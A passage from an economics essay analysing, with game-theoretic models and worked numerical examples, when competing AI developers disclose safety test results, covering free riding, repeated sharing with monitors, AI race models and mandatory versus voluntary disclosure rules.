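Firms also need the right evidence. A firm that benefits from its rivals' effort must be able to prove that effort is at least as worthwhile as its test shows, which it can do by demonstrating the weakness and a filter that works. If rivals' effort harms the firm, it must instead prove that effort is no more worthwhile than its test shows. This is far harder because it is difficult to show that no good filter exists. Full disclosure is therefore more plausible in the cooperative part of the model than the symmetry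 of the theorem suggests.

### Agreeing to share before the results arrive

A firm can also decide whether to disclose a test result before it knows the result, as a developer does when it signs an agreement to share next year's results. Goltsman and Pavlov note that most research on sharing between competitors assumes this order.

In the core model, suppose again that the results 1 and 3 are equally likely. Firm 1's expected profit is 11.39 + 5.33b if it commits to silence and 11.78 + 5.33b if it commits to disclosure. Firm 2 also gains 0.22 on average from disclosure. The externality doesn't affect firm 1's decision, because disclosure raises the rival's effort after a high result and lowers it by the same amount after a low one. Even a firm harmed by its rival's safety would therefore commit to disclosure. A firm may regret the commitment after a low result. With b at zero, it then earns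 5.56, but would have earned 6.72 if its rival had still expected an average result.

*A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (Raith, 1996) brought almost all earlier models of such commitments into one framework. Currarini and Feri, in *Information sharing in oligopoly*, explain Raith's results by two effects. Rivals learn about their own conditions from the disclosure, which raises the disclosing firm's expected profit if actions are complements and lowers it if they are substitutes. Rivals also learn about the disclosing firm, which in Raith's model always raises that firm's expected profit.

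A firm should therefore commit to disclosing private-value information whether actions are complements or substitutes. With common-value information, it should disclose if actions are complements and conceal if they are substitutes. Each policy is best whatever the other firms do. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, had already found a case in which firms conceal information. When firms choose how much to produce and are uncertain about demand for the whole market, sharing nothing is the only equilibrium, however closely their private estimates are correlated.

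Jin (2000), in *A Comment on "A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly"*, corrected Raith's conclusion about private-value information for firms that compete on price, and showed that such a firm should always conceal its costs. Dai and Merotto's version of price competition suggests why. When rivals know that a firm's costs are high, they expect it to charge a high price and raise their own, which sends it extra customers when it earns least from each one. When they know its costs are low, they cut their prices and take customers away when it earns most from each one. Raith's profit function, as Currarini and Feri write it, has no term that lets a firm's private information change how its rivals' actions affect its profit.

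Safety results could easily have this property. For example, a developer that finds more to fix might lose more customers when a rival becomes safer. We can represent this in the core model by replacing b with −t₁ for firm 1 and keeping q at 0.5. Efforts are still complements, but with the low result firm 1 now earns 0.89 if it discloses and 1.39 if it never discloses. With the high result it earns 0 if it discloses and 0.06 if it doesn't, so it stays silent after either result. The cooperative view therefore holds only if efforts are complementary and the firms with the most useful discoveries aren't the ones that safer rivals hurt most.

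### Why a larger pool can be easier to sustain

Currarini and Feri also report Raith's condition for reciprocal sharing of common-value information to leave firms better off than no sharing:

ε/δ < 2/(n + 1).

Here n is the number of firms, ε measures how strongly one firm's action reduces the return on another's, and δ measures how quickly the return on a firm's own action falls as it does more. Complements have a negative ε, so they always satisfy the condition, and pooling results about shared hazards would then be profitable for any number of firms. For substitutes, the condition gets harder to meet as firms are added. The condition is also rather strict, because under Kirby's formula it corresponds to nearly perfect private estimates. With two firms and very poor estimates, pooling is profitable up to a ratio of about 0.83 instead of 0.67.

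Liu and Rahimian (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Privacy-Preserving Information Sharing in Oligopoly Competition*, reach an apparently opposite conclusion, that reciprocal sharing becomes easier with more firms. In their model, firms sell identical products, choose how much to produce, and each have a noisy estimate of demand. Full sharing is an equilibrium if the ratio of noise variance to demand variance is below a limit that increases with n. The table compares that limit, calculated from their formula, with Raith's condition.

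| Number of firms | Pooling beats no sharing if ε/δ is below | No firm leaves a full pool if relative noise is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | no level works |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.39 |

Raith's condition comes from comparing a market where every firm shares with one where none does. Liu and Rahimian's comes from asking whether one firm would leave a pool while all the others stay. That firm would have to rely on its own estimate while facing competitors that still shared theirs. The larger the pool, the more information the firm gives up by leaving.

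Both conclusions can hold in the same market. Identical products and constant unit costs give an ε/δ of 1, which is above Raith's limit for any number of firms. Ten firms with reasonably good estimates would therefore all stay in a pool that leaves each of them poorer than if it had never existed, so staying in an information exchange does not prove that members profit from it. Kirby found that consumers always gain from such a pool, so it may still benefit the public even if its members dislike it.

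Smaller agreements can succeed where an industry-wide pool would fail. Currarini and Feri (2007), in *Bilateral Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, found that some sharing can occur in equilibrium when firms may make exclusive deals in pairs. If the errors in firms' estimates are correlated, two firms that compare estimates can better predict what the other firms will do, while those firms learn nothing about them. For shared hazards, such deals only partly help, because firms outside them keep selling products with the same weakness.

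Security information resembles safety results more closely than demand forecasts do. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models two firms that compete on price and choose how much to invest in security technology and how much security information to share. In the model, investment and sharing are complements, so an arrangement that encourages one also encourages the other. Sharing is worth more to larger firms. It is also worth more when the firms' products are closer substitutes, whereas in Raith's condition closer substitutes make pooling less attractive. Whether sharing is profitable therefore depends on what firms share and how they compete, as well as how strongly they compete.

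### When rivals cannot check the result

All of these arguments assume that firms cannot falsify what they share. If they could, the positive spillovers that make disclosure attractive would also undermine it. If b is positive, every firm wants its rivals to believe that effort is highly productive, so every firm would announce a high result and none would believe the others.

The intermediary in Dai and Merotto's study can sometimes help, even though it cannot check the reports and firms can ignore its recommendations. In their scheme, firms report only whether their result is above or below a cutoff. The intermediary sometimes reveals when all reports are low, and otherwise sends an uninformative message. A firm that reports a low result therefore learns something about its rivals' plans, while one that reports a high result learns nothing but gets more effort from its rivals on average.

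This works only if information is valuable enough to the firms with low results to make up for the lower effort. In the investment example, let μ be firms' average productivity and θ the lowest possible productivity. The condition for any useful communication is

b < (μ − 3θ)q/2 − (μ − θ)q².

Suppose average productivity is 10 and the lowest is 0. With b at 0.5, communication is possible only when q is between about 0.14 and 0.36. When complementarity is weaker than that, firms have little use for knowing what their rivals will do, and when it is stronger, they are too eager to make their rivals work harder. Once b exceeds 0.625, communication is impossible at any degree of complementarity.

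Even a successful intermediary has to withhold some information. If it revealed every report, firms would learn just as much by lying as by telling the truth, so their only remaining incentive would be to exaggerate. Honest reports are also harder to get when only some of the competing firms take part, because each firm then learns less in return for its report. Yet in this example the firms' combined profit would be highest if all of them knew everything. Agreements signed in advance, or results that rivals can check, are therefore worth much more than a trusted intermediary.

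### How complementary effort can stay low

Complementarity makes a firm's effort depend on the effort it expects from its rivals, so low expectations can be self-fulfilling. The core model had only one equilibrium for any pair of known results because q was below 1, so each firm responded to a change in its rival's effort with a smaller change of its own. With stronger complementarity, the model may have more than one equilibrium.

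Let q be 1.5, let effort range from 0 to 4, and let t be −1 for both firms, so that effort loses money for a firm that makes it alone. If firm 2 makes no effort, firm 1's best choice is also none. If firm 2 makes an effort of 4, firm 1's best choice is also the maximum, 4. Both outcomes are equilibria. A third equilibrium, with both firms at 2, is unstable because a slight change by either firm leads both away from it. With b at zero, each firm earns nothing in the low equilibrium and 12 in the high one, but neither can move them from the low to the high equilibrium by changing only its own effort.

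Disclosure can sometimes move the industry out of the low equilibrium. Suppose firm 1 discovers a cheaper way to make its product safe, which raises t₁ to 1, and proves it to firm 2. Firm 2 now knows that firm 1 will make an effort of at least 1 whatever happens, so firm 2 does best to make an effort of at least 0.5. Firm 1 expects this and makes a greater effort in response, and the same reasoning repeats until both firms reach 4. This process starts only if t₁ rises above about 0.67. If t₁ rises only to 0.5, firm 1 makes a small effort on its own, but firm 2 still does best to make none, and the low equilibrium survives.

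Hagenbach and colleagues prove that full disclosure is possible if firms always settle on the highest-effort equilibrium once results are known, and also if they always settle on the lowest. An industry could therefore publish every test result and still do very little about them, because each firm correctly expects the others to do very little.

Firms may even prefer the low equilibrium, in which neither makes any effort. In the same example, each firm earns 12 + 4b in the high equilibrium and nothing in the low one, so both are better off in the low one if b is below −3. A firm that discovers the cheaper method has more to gain from high effort. It earns 20 + 4b if it discloses the method and both firms move to an effort of 4, and 0.5 if its rival never learns of the method and makes no effort, so it is better off keeping quiet only if b is below about −4.9.

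## The view that rivalry defeats disclosure

In the cooperative view, a firm proves to its rival that safety effort is worthwhile so that the rival will work harder on safety, and the core model assumed that the firm loses nothing by doing so. Pessimists can accept that efforts are complements and still doubt that the benefit makes up for what a firm loses by telling its competitors. Competition increases many of these losses, such as those from copied remedies and poached engineers, and also makes a firm value its rival's safety less.

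### How much cost disclosure can bear

Suppose q stays at 0.5, b at zero and t₂ at 3, and t₁ is 1 or 3 with equal probability. Firm 1 can still prove its result, but it now pays c to do so.

A firm with the low result never pays to prove it, because it wants its rival, firm 2, to expect a high one. The outcome therefore depends on whether a firm with the high result pays to prove it, which depends on what firm 2 infers if the firm discloses nothing.

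Suppose firm 2 expects a firm with the high result to disclose it, and therefore takes silence to mean the low result. Using the earlier figures, a firm with the high result then earns 14.22 if it stays silent and 18 − c if it discloses, so disclosure is an equilibrium if c is below 3.78.

Now suppose firm 2 expects silence after either result. A silent firm with the high result then earns 16.06. If c is above 1.94, this is more than 18 − c, so silence is an equilibrium.

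Firm 1 discloses the high result if disclosure costs 1.5, and never does if it costs 4. At 2.5, either outcome is possible. If firms expect disclosure, silence looks bad enough to make disclosing worth the cost. If they expect silence, nobody thinks badly of a silent firm, so firm 1 stays silent. The same calculation with other values of b and q gives the limits below.

| Complementarity (q) | Direct effect of rival's effort (b) | Disclosure is an equilibrium if c is below | Silence is an equilibrium if c is above |
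|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 3.78 | 1.94 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.44 | 1.28 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

In the second row, a safer rival takes customers from firm 1. Disclosing the high result raises the rival's effort by 1.33 if the rival would have taken silence to mean the low result, and by 0.67 if it would have taken silence to mean an average one. Because b is −1, firm 1 loses those same amounts, so both limits fall. Disclosure at a cost of 2.5 is no longer an equilibrium, although the efforts are as complementary as before.

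Halving q lowers both limits much more, to about a seventh of their original values. Weaker complementarity reduces firm 2's response to the news and also makes each unit of that response worth less to firm 1. Showing that firms' efforts are complements therefore doesn't show that they will disclose. The efforts must be strong complements, or a firm must lose very little by disclosing.

Expectations decide the outcome over a range of costs only because the test has two possible results. If t₁ is instead equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 3, with q at 0.5 and b at zero, there is one equilibrium, with a threshold like Verrecchia's. Firm 1 then hides 36 per cent of results at a cost of 0.5, 83 per cent at a cost of 1.5, and all of them once the cost passes 1.94. At a cost of 2.5, favourable expectations therefore can't sustain disclosure as they could with two possible results.

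### How disclosure sharpens price competition

The core model represents all customer behavior with b and c. Models of price competition include the choices of customers and rivals explicitly, and in some of them firms don't disclose even when disclosure is free.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that developer A has proved its chatbot is worth 100 to the keenest customer. Other customers value it at some fraction of that, spread evenly down to zero. On the same scale, developer B's chatbot is worth either 30 or 80, with equal probability, and B can prove which. Neither firm has production costs, and customers do not infer B's quality from its price.

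| What customers know about B | A's price | B's price | B's profit per potential customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is worth 30 | 37.8 | 5.7 | 1.53 |
| Nothing, so they expect 55 | 26.1 | 7.2 | 2.08 |
| It is worth 80 | 12.5 | 5.0 | 1.56 |

If B proves that its product is worth 80, the two products look so alike that A halves its price and B has to cut its price too. Proving that the product is worth 30 makes customers think less of it. B therefore earns about a third more by staying silent, whichever result it has. Unraveling requires that a firm always earn more when customers think better of its product, which isn't the case here. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, because if customers take silence to mean 30, B earns slightly more by proving that its product is worth 80. But B earns less in that equilibrium than in the one where it stays silent.

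*Competition and Disclosure* (Board, 2009) shows that competition can undermine full disclosure even when disclosing is free, and that sometimes only high-quality firms disclose. A law that requires disclosure can then make firms compete harder, which benefits consumers at the firms' expense. Hotz and Xiao, in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, reach a similar result for products with several attributes and customers with different tastes. Better-informed customers switch more readily when prices change, so prices and profits fall, and even a firm with a high-quality product may prefer not to disclose.

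When disclosure is costly, competition can also reduce the gain from it. Suppose two developers each charge 6 and serve half the market, with customers spread evenly in how strongly they prefer one product over the other. One developer can prove a result that adds 3 to what every customer would pay for its product. If it does, its rival cuts its price to 5, so the developer can raise its own only to 7. Its profit per customer in the whole market rises from 3 to 4.08, a gain of 1.08. A cartel that set both prices would face no such price cut, and its profit would rise by 1.69. If disclosure cost 1.5, the cartel would publish the result but the competing developer would not.

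Levin, Peck and Ye (2009), in *Quality Disclosure and Competition*, find more generally that competing firms disclose less than a cartel would for products of this kind. The rival's price cut discourages disclosure, and this outweighs an effect in the other direction. A competing firm ignores the loss to its rival when disclosure takes the rival's customers, whereas a cartel would count that loss, which is 0.92 in the example. Levin and colleagues also find that firms disclose more than would maximise the total gains of firms and customers, but less than would be best for customers. Guo and Zhao (2009), in *Voluntary Quality Disclosure and Market Interaction*, likewise find that two competing firms reveal less than a monopolist, and that when firms disclose in turn, the first reveals even less.

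Prices may also partly substitute for disclosure. In *Strategic Disclosure and Signaling of Product Quality with Price Competition*, Janssen and Roy (2011) model customers who can infer quality from a firm's price. They argue that this, together with competition between firms, explains why firms so rarely disclose quality voluntarily.

These models treat quality as fixed and leave out accidents that frighten customers away from every firm, so they apply poorly to results about shared hazards. They apply better to a result such as one developer's failure rate, provided customers care enough about it to pay more or switch. In these models, a firm also has no reason to hide anything from its rivals as long as customers don't find out, so a developer worried about a price war could still warn its competitors privately.

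### Free riding on what others share

Private warnings matter most for hazards that all firms share. Suppose again that both firms in the core model have the same return on effort, 1 or 3, and only firm 1 has tested. With q at 0.5 and b at zero, disclosing the high result is an equilibrium if c is below 10, and staying silent is an equilibrium if c is above 5.5. These limits are much higher than for a result about firm 1 alone, because firm 2 responds more strongly to news of a shared hazard. A defender of the cooperative view can fairly say that rivalry suppresses this kind of news only when it is very costly.

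But disclosure benefits firm 2 at the expense of firm 1, which did the testing. At a cost of 6, disclosure and silence are both possible equilibria. Averaged over the two results, firm 1 earns 7 with disclosure and 8.5 with silence, while firm 2 earns 10 with disclosure and 8 with silence. Disclosure therefore raises their combined profit by 0.5. If each firm were equally likely to discover the next hazard, both would gain from a deal to share warnings. Each would also like to receive the other's warnings without giving any.

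Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *On the Role of Public and Private Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, model such a deal for information about cyberattacks. In their simplest example, a firm gains G from every other firm that shares and loses L if it shares. With N firms, each earns (N − 1)G − L if all share and nothing if none do. If there are six firms, as in the Frontier Model Forum's agreement, and G is 1 and L is 3, each firm earns 2 when all share. A firm that withholds while the other five share earns 5. A firm earns 3 more by withholding, whatever the others do, so in a single round no firm shares and all earn nothing.

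This conclusion depends on two assumptions. Naghizadeh and Liu assume that a firm loses more by sharing than it gains in trust from customers and partners. They also hold each firm's security spending fixed, so a firm that shares cannot lead its rivals to take more care, which is the response the cooperative view relies on. They fixed spending because they think shared information substitutes for it. In their view, a firm that receives good warnings can spend less on protecting itself, which would give the others even less reason to warn it.

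Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) studied the case where shared information is a substitute for a firm's own security spending. In their model, a law that forces firms to share lowers that spending, though it can still leave society better off. Firms do not share voluntarily unless they have some other incentive, such as a charge on each firm for the other's losses. Gal-Or and Ghose's model, in which sharing and spending are complements, gives the opposite answer when sharing attracts enough customers. Both results concern the same activity, so the argument about free riding depends on whether a warning leads its recipient to spend more or less, and on how much customers reward the sender.

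### Sharing again and again

Developers test new models all the time, so they can make sharing today a condition of receiving warnings tomorrow. Let δ be the value today of a profit of 1 in the next round. Suppose the six firms share until one of them withholds, and then stop for good. An honest firm earns 2 in every round, worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that withholds earns 5 once and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays if

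2/(1 − δ) ≥ 5, so δ ≥ 0.6.

In general δ has to be at least L/[(N − 1)G]. A larger group makes this easier, as in Liu and Rahimian's model.

The calculation assumes that the other firms notice cheating at once. If they need four rounds to notice, the cheating firm earns 5 in each of those rounds, and δ has to be at least 0.88. Withholding is hard to notice because a firm that reports nothing may have found nothing. Naghizadeh and Liu therefore assume that firms detect it imperfectly. A monitor, such as a government body or research group, correctly flags a withholding firm with probability α and wrongly flags an honest firm with probability ε.

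Such a monitor can be enough. In an example with two firms, when the monitor flags one firm and clears the other, the flagged firm loses future profits worth L/(α − ε) and the other firm gains the same amount. Withholding then raises a firm's expected loss by L, which cancels what the firm saves. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of withholding (α) and wrongly accuses 10 per cent of honest firms (ε), the penalty must be 1.25 times L. At 60 and 40 per cent, it must be 5 times L. Honest firms also sometimes pay the penalty, because the monitor makes mistakes even when everyone shares.

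Naghizadeh and Liu prove that sufficiently patient firms can achieve almost full sharing with a monitor of this kind. Groups of more than two firms can also achieve it without a monitor if they have a place to report their suspicions of one another. A firm's future does not depend on what it reports about others, so it has no reason to lie.

This is a good reply to the claim that withholding is always best, but it doesn't show that firms will share, because never sharing is also an equilibrium of the repeated game. Sustained sharing requires someone to watch the firms or collect their suspicions, and the proof assumes that this arrangement already exists and costs nothing. The firms must also value the future highly, and a developer that expects one firm to win a decisive lead soon may not care much about losing access to next year's warnings.

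### When rivals know each other's position in a race

Models of AI races cover that situation, but they mostly deal with disclosing capability, meaning how advanced a developer's AI is or how the developer built it. A safety result concerns a danger, a safeguard or a remedy. A finding that secrecy about capability reduces risk is therefore no reason to keep the disguised requests secret.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in a journal in 2016) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it and 1 − e to each of the others, so e measures the hostility between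 teams.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut raises the chance of disaster. These effects balance at s = µ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that number exceeds 1. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut safety most. If all capabilities are public, the leader cuts safety when the second team is close behind and can be careful when its lead is large.

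The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Hostility and range of capability | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues stress that ignorance is always safest, but a developer cannot easily avoid knowing how good its own models are. The last two columns are therefore the useful comparison for disclosure. Publishing capabilities raises the risk when rivals are bitter and skill matters a lot, but lowers it when they are less hostile and can gain a lot by cutting corners.

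The model also gives the whole prize to whichever team is ahead by any margin. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft, add luck, so that a small lead improves a team's chances without settling the race. When teams learn each other's positions, those that are close cut corners on safety, while those that are far apart compete less. Emery and colleagues find that publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when small leads are highly decisive. In less decisive races, publishing is often safer. If customers can easily switch to a later and better chatbot, a small lead is less decisive, and there is much less reason to worry about publishing capabilities.

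In both models, teams choose their safety once and cannot respond to what they later see. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms adjust their development speed continuously. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, and a firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's.

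Take the simple case where the danger is a constant rate λ whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), and they take on the danger λ. They therefore prefer keeping pace if λ is above that amount. A firm whose rival will race regardless gives up more by slowing down, namely (1 − g)α, since it falls behind. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1:

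- If λ is below 0.5, firms that start level at the edge of safety cannot sustain a slower pace, because either does better by racing.
- If λ is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping pace are equilibria.
- If λ is above 1, racing is no longer an equilibrium, since a firm gains by slowing down even when its rival does not.

In the middle range, the outcome depends on what firms expect of each other, as it did in the core model at a disclosure cost of 2.5. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in this range in which a firm with a small lead slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival never slows, slowing earns the leader 0.340 instead of 0.345, relative to its initial profit. This small loss is enough to keep the leader racing, even though both firms would prefer the slower equilibrium.

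Here, knowing a rival's capability helps firms keep to a slower pace. If each firm sees the other's progress only when a model is deployed, some time after it was developed, a firm could race in secret and build a lead before its rival reacted. With the same numbers and constant danger, Fudenberg and Koh's formula puts the longest delay that firms can tolerate at 0.61 when λ is 0.9 and only 0.09 when λ is 0.6. One unit of time is how long a racing firm needs to gain one unit of capability. Longer delays make secret racing profitable, so firms no longer keep to the slower pace. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators who work inside developers, such as METR, could shorten the delay. Firms would benefit from committing in advance to admit evaluators, though a firm already racing in secret would not want to let them in.

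### Publishing capability and publishing safety

Disclosing how capable a model is differs from disclosing how to build it. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies what would happen if every developer published all its capability findings immediately. In the paper's economic model, each developer ordinarily chooses how much computing power to use to make its AI more capable. Using more improves its chance of winning a commercial prize but raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy every developer's business.

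A developer accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger enough. With three developers, the required reduction is 8.3 percentage points of cumulative hazard (the monthly risk added up over the whole period). If one rule set the same research share for all three, the required reduction would be 0.25 points. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 points of the difference, and another 0.5 arises because each developer counts only a third of the danger its own research adds.

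Full publication removes both parts. All developers learn every finding at once, so none can get ahead by moving faster. Each developer's research also advances everyone's models, so it brings forward the shared benefit and adds to the shared danger in the same proportion. Developers then slow to the pace they would choose together. In Gan's illustration, that pace lengthens the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 6. The 75 per cent is an assumption taken from a scenario. Gan also reports results for a starting risk of 25 per cent, which the slower pace cuts to about 4.

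In practice, publication would be less complete than the result assumes. Developers can keep some research private or regain a head start by delaying publication, and the model leaves out foreign rivals who read the findings. The result also assumes that everyone publishes. A developer that published alone would give its rivals its best methods and receive none of theirs. Competition therefore gives each developer a reason not to publish first, even though it also makes full publication valuable.

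Safety findings, by contrast, make development less dangerous at any given speed, which gives developers less reason to hold back. In Gan's model, making safety research 25 per cent more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 63 per cent if developers kept their original speed. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66 per cent. For productivity gains of 25 to 100 per cent, faster racing cancels 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk. The model doesn't include disclosure of safety results, but pooling results could plausibly raise productivity in this way. If so, sharing them would still reduce risk, but by less than if developers kept their original speed.

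By the same reasoning, safety audits have limited effect. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls and outside audits. It does not limit speed or require companies to publish the auditors' findings. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the risk from 75 to 54 per cent, while the share for capability research rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

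Race models differ on whether one careful firm makes the others more careful. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between safety and being first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. According to the University of Chicago's account of the research, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, when a firm can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. That would give firms a reason to disclose their safety effort, as long as rivals believed them.

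Gan finds a weaker and less certain response. If one of three developers slows to the pace they would choose together, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the industry gets 27 per cent of the risk reduction that a common rule would bring. When a developer slows down slightly, its rivals also slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each developer's business without it, where N is the number of developers. Otherwise they speed up. The threshold is 3 times for three developers and 24 times for six. If one developer proves that it is being careful, its rivals could therefore slow down in a small industry but speed up in a larger one.

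The number of firms also matters in the Chicago model, where each firm moves resources from safety to speed as the number grows. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them whether or not they took part. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think this helps explain why some AI companies call for regulation while spending billions on development. A rule that binds every firm frees each one from the pressure to cut safety to keep up.

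## The view that disclosure needs rules or an outside body

Supporters of rules accept much of the pessimists' analysis. If each developer withholds safety information because it expects the others to, or because the first to disclose loses customers, one well-meaning firm cannot change the industry, but a rule that binds every firm might.

### What a rule can change

In the free-riding example, each of the six firms gains 3 by withholding its warnings, whatever the others do. If a government fines firms that withhold and catches half of them, any fine above 6 makes sharing each firm's best choice. All six then share, so none pays the fine and each earns 2 instead of nothing.

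A rule can also move an industry from one equilibrium to another. When proving a high result cost 2.5 in the core model, disclosure and silence were both equilibria. A duty to disclose leads firms to expect disclosure, and a temporary duty may be enough. Once firm 2 takes silence to mean a low result, a firm with the high result earns 15.5 by disclosing and 14.22 by hiding it, so it would keep disclosing even if the government repealed the duty. If disclosure cost 4, the firm would stop disclosing after the repeal.

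The firms don't necessarily gain from such a duty. At a cost of 2.5, having to disclose either result lowers firm 1's expected profit from 11.39 to 9.28 and raises firm 2's by only 0.22. The case for the duty then depends on benefits to customers and bystanders, whom the model leaves out.

Governments are also better able than customers to distinguish a firm that has not tested from one hiding a bad result. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that a state can demand documents and compel testimony under oath, whereas an auditor hired to certify that a firm has no result may be unable to find out whether this is true. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (2026) makes a related case for enforceable rules, since developers can otherwise choose which benchmark results to publish and profit from omitting the rest.

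### How a duty to disclose can stop firms testing

A firm can comply with a duty to disclose its test results by not testing. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) showed in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* that, as a result, a seller may test and disclose when disclosure is voluntary but do neither when it is compulsory.

The earlier example, with five equally likely safety levels worth 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 to a customer, shows how. Suppose a developer learns its level only by testing, the test costs 1, and customers cannot see who has tested.

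When disclosure is voluntary, customers who believed that no developer had tested would pay a silent one 30, the average. A developer could then test in secret, publish a result of 40 or 50, and otherwise stay silent and collect 30. It would receive 36 on average, a gain of 6 from a test that costs 1. Customers therefore expect developers to test and become suspicious of silence, and unraveling pushes the price of a silent developer's product down to 10. A developer that skipped the test would also receive 10, so all of them test and publish.

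Suppose the law requires any developer that tests to publish the result, and the government enforces this perfectly. Customers then know that a silent developer has not tested, so they pay it 30. A developer that tests also receives 30 on average, but it has to pay for the test.

| | Voluntary disclosure | Compulsory disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a silent developer's product | 10 | 30 |
| Expected earnings without a test | 10 | 30 |
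| Expected earnings with a test | 29 | 29 |
| Outcome | All test and publish | None test |

The duty leaves developers slightly better off and customers with no information. Voluntary disclosure doesn't always do better, because it has two equilibria when the test costs between 6 and 20. All developers test if customers assume the worst of silence, and none do if customers assume that silent firms have not tested.

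Real developers have other reasons to test, such as finding defects they can repair, so a disclosure duty would hardly end testing. It would mostly discourage optional tests for dangers that nobody has asked about. The developer in the running example used such a test to find the disguised requests.

### Whether the lost tests matter

Requiring firms to disclose every test result may be worthwhile even if they run fewer tests. Polinsky and Shavell find that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, in a model where customers differ in how much they value a product and firms differ in what a test costs them. A test is always worth more to a firm under voluntary disclosure, because the firm can hide bad results and because customers pay less for an untested product than they would under mandatory disclosure.

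In two of their examples, 90 per cent of customers value the product at 5 and the rest at 7. The expected harm to a user is either 4 or 6. Testing costs 0.2 for half the firms and 1 for the other half. Welfare is the value customers get, minus the harm they suffer and the cost of testing.

| | Low harm in 80% of products | Low harm in 25% of products |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a test to the firm, voluntary disclosure | 0.53 | 0.218 |
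| Value of a test to the firm, compulsory disclosure | 0.22 | 0.175 |
| Firms that test, voluntary disclosure | half | half |
| Firms that test, compulsory disclosure | half | none |
| Welfare, voluntary disclosure | 0.70 | 0.163 |
| Welfare, compulsory disclosure | 0.79 | 0.15 |

In the first example, the same firms test under both rules, so a duty to disclose gives customers more information. In the second, the duty lowers the value of a test to just below its cost of 0.2, so even the firms with cheap tests don't test. The loss from the duty in the second example is much smaller than the gain in the first, but these are only examples, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition for when each rule is better.

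Polinsky and Shavell's model fits AI imperfectly. It assumes that all the harm falls on the people who buy the product, so it leaves out harm to someone who suffers a cyberattack planned with another person's chatbot. Customers would have little reason to pay less for a product with that danger, so voluntary disclosure would give developers little reason to test for it. They also assume that each firm makes a different product, to keep one firm's results from affecting the others, and this excludes shared hazards.

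Liability law could make the choice between the two rules matter less. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Customers then don't need to know the risk before they buy, and both disclosure rules lead to the same result. If customers can protect themselves by using the product carefully, the firm wants to publish bad news, because that care reduces the total cost of using the product. Strict liability has these effects only if the firm can pay for the harm, and an AI catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns.

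Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, earlier reached a conclusion more favourable to disclosure duties. Shavell found that sellers who are allowed to hide bad results test too much, because part of their gain comes from misleading buyers rather than from making anything more valuable. Requiring sellers to disclose corrects this. But buyers may need the freedom to stay silent if they are to look for useful information at all.

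In *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) show that Shavell's result for sellers depends on the seller knowing no more than the buyer before the test. Their example is a homeowner who suspects that there is water under the house. If the owner must disclose a surveyor's findings, the owner may skip the survey and let buyers assume the house is sound. But surveys are most useful for houses whose owners suspect a problem, since a buyer who knows about the water can repair the damage. A developer whose staff already suspect a weakness has the same reason not to look for it.

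In Bar-Gill and Porat's basic model, the duty to disclose still does better than voluntary disclosure. Voluntary disclosure can do better when, for instance, the cost of investigating varies between sellers. They also study a compromise in which the seller must disclose, but only after the sale. This encourages more testing than a duty to disclose before the sale, and still reveals bad news in time for repairs.

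They add that disclosure stays voluntary only if the law lets a seller lie when a buyer asks whether it tested and got bad news. Otherwise, the seller has to disclose whenever a buyer asks. A large business customer that can demand a truthful answer in its contract may therefore get results that the public never sees.

### Penalties that lead to more silence

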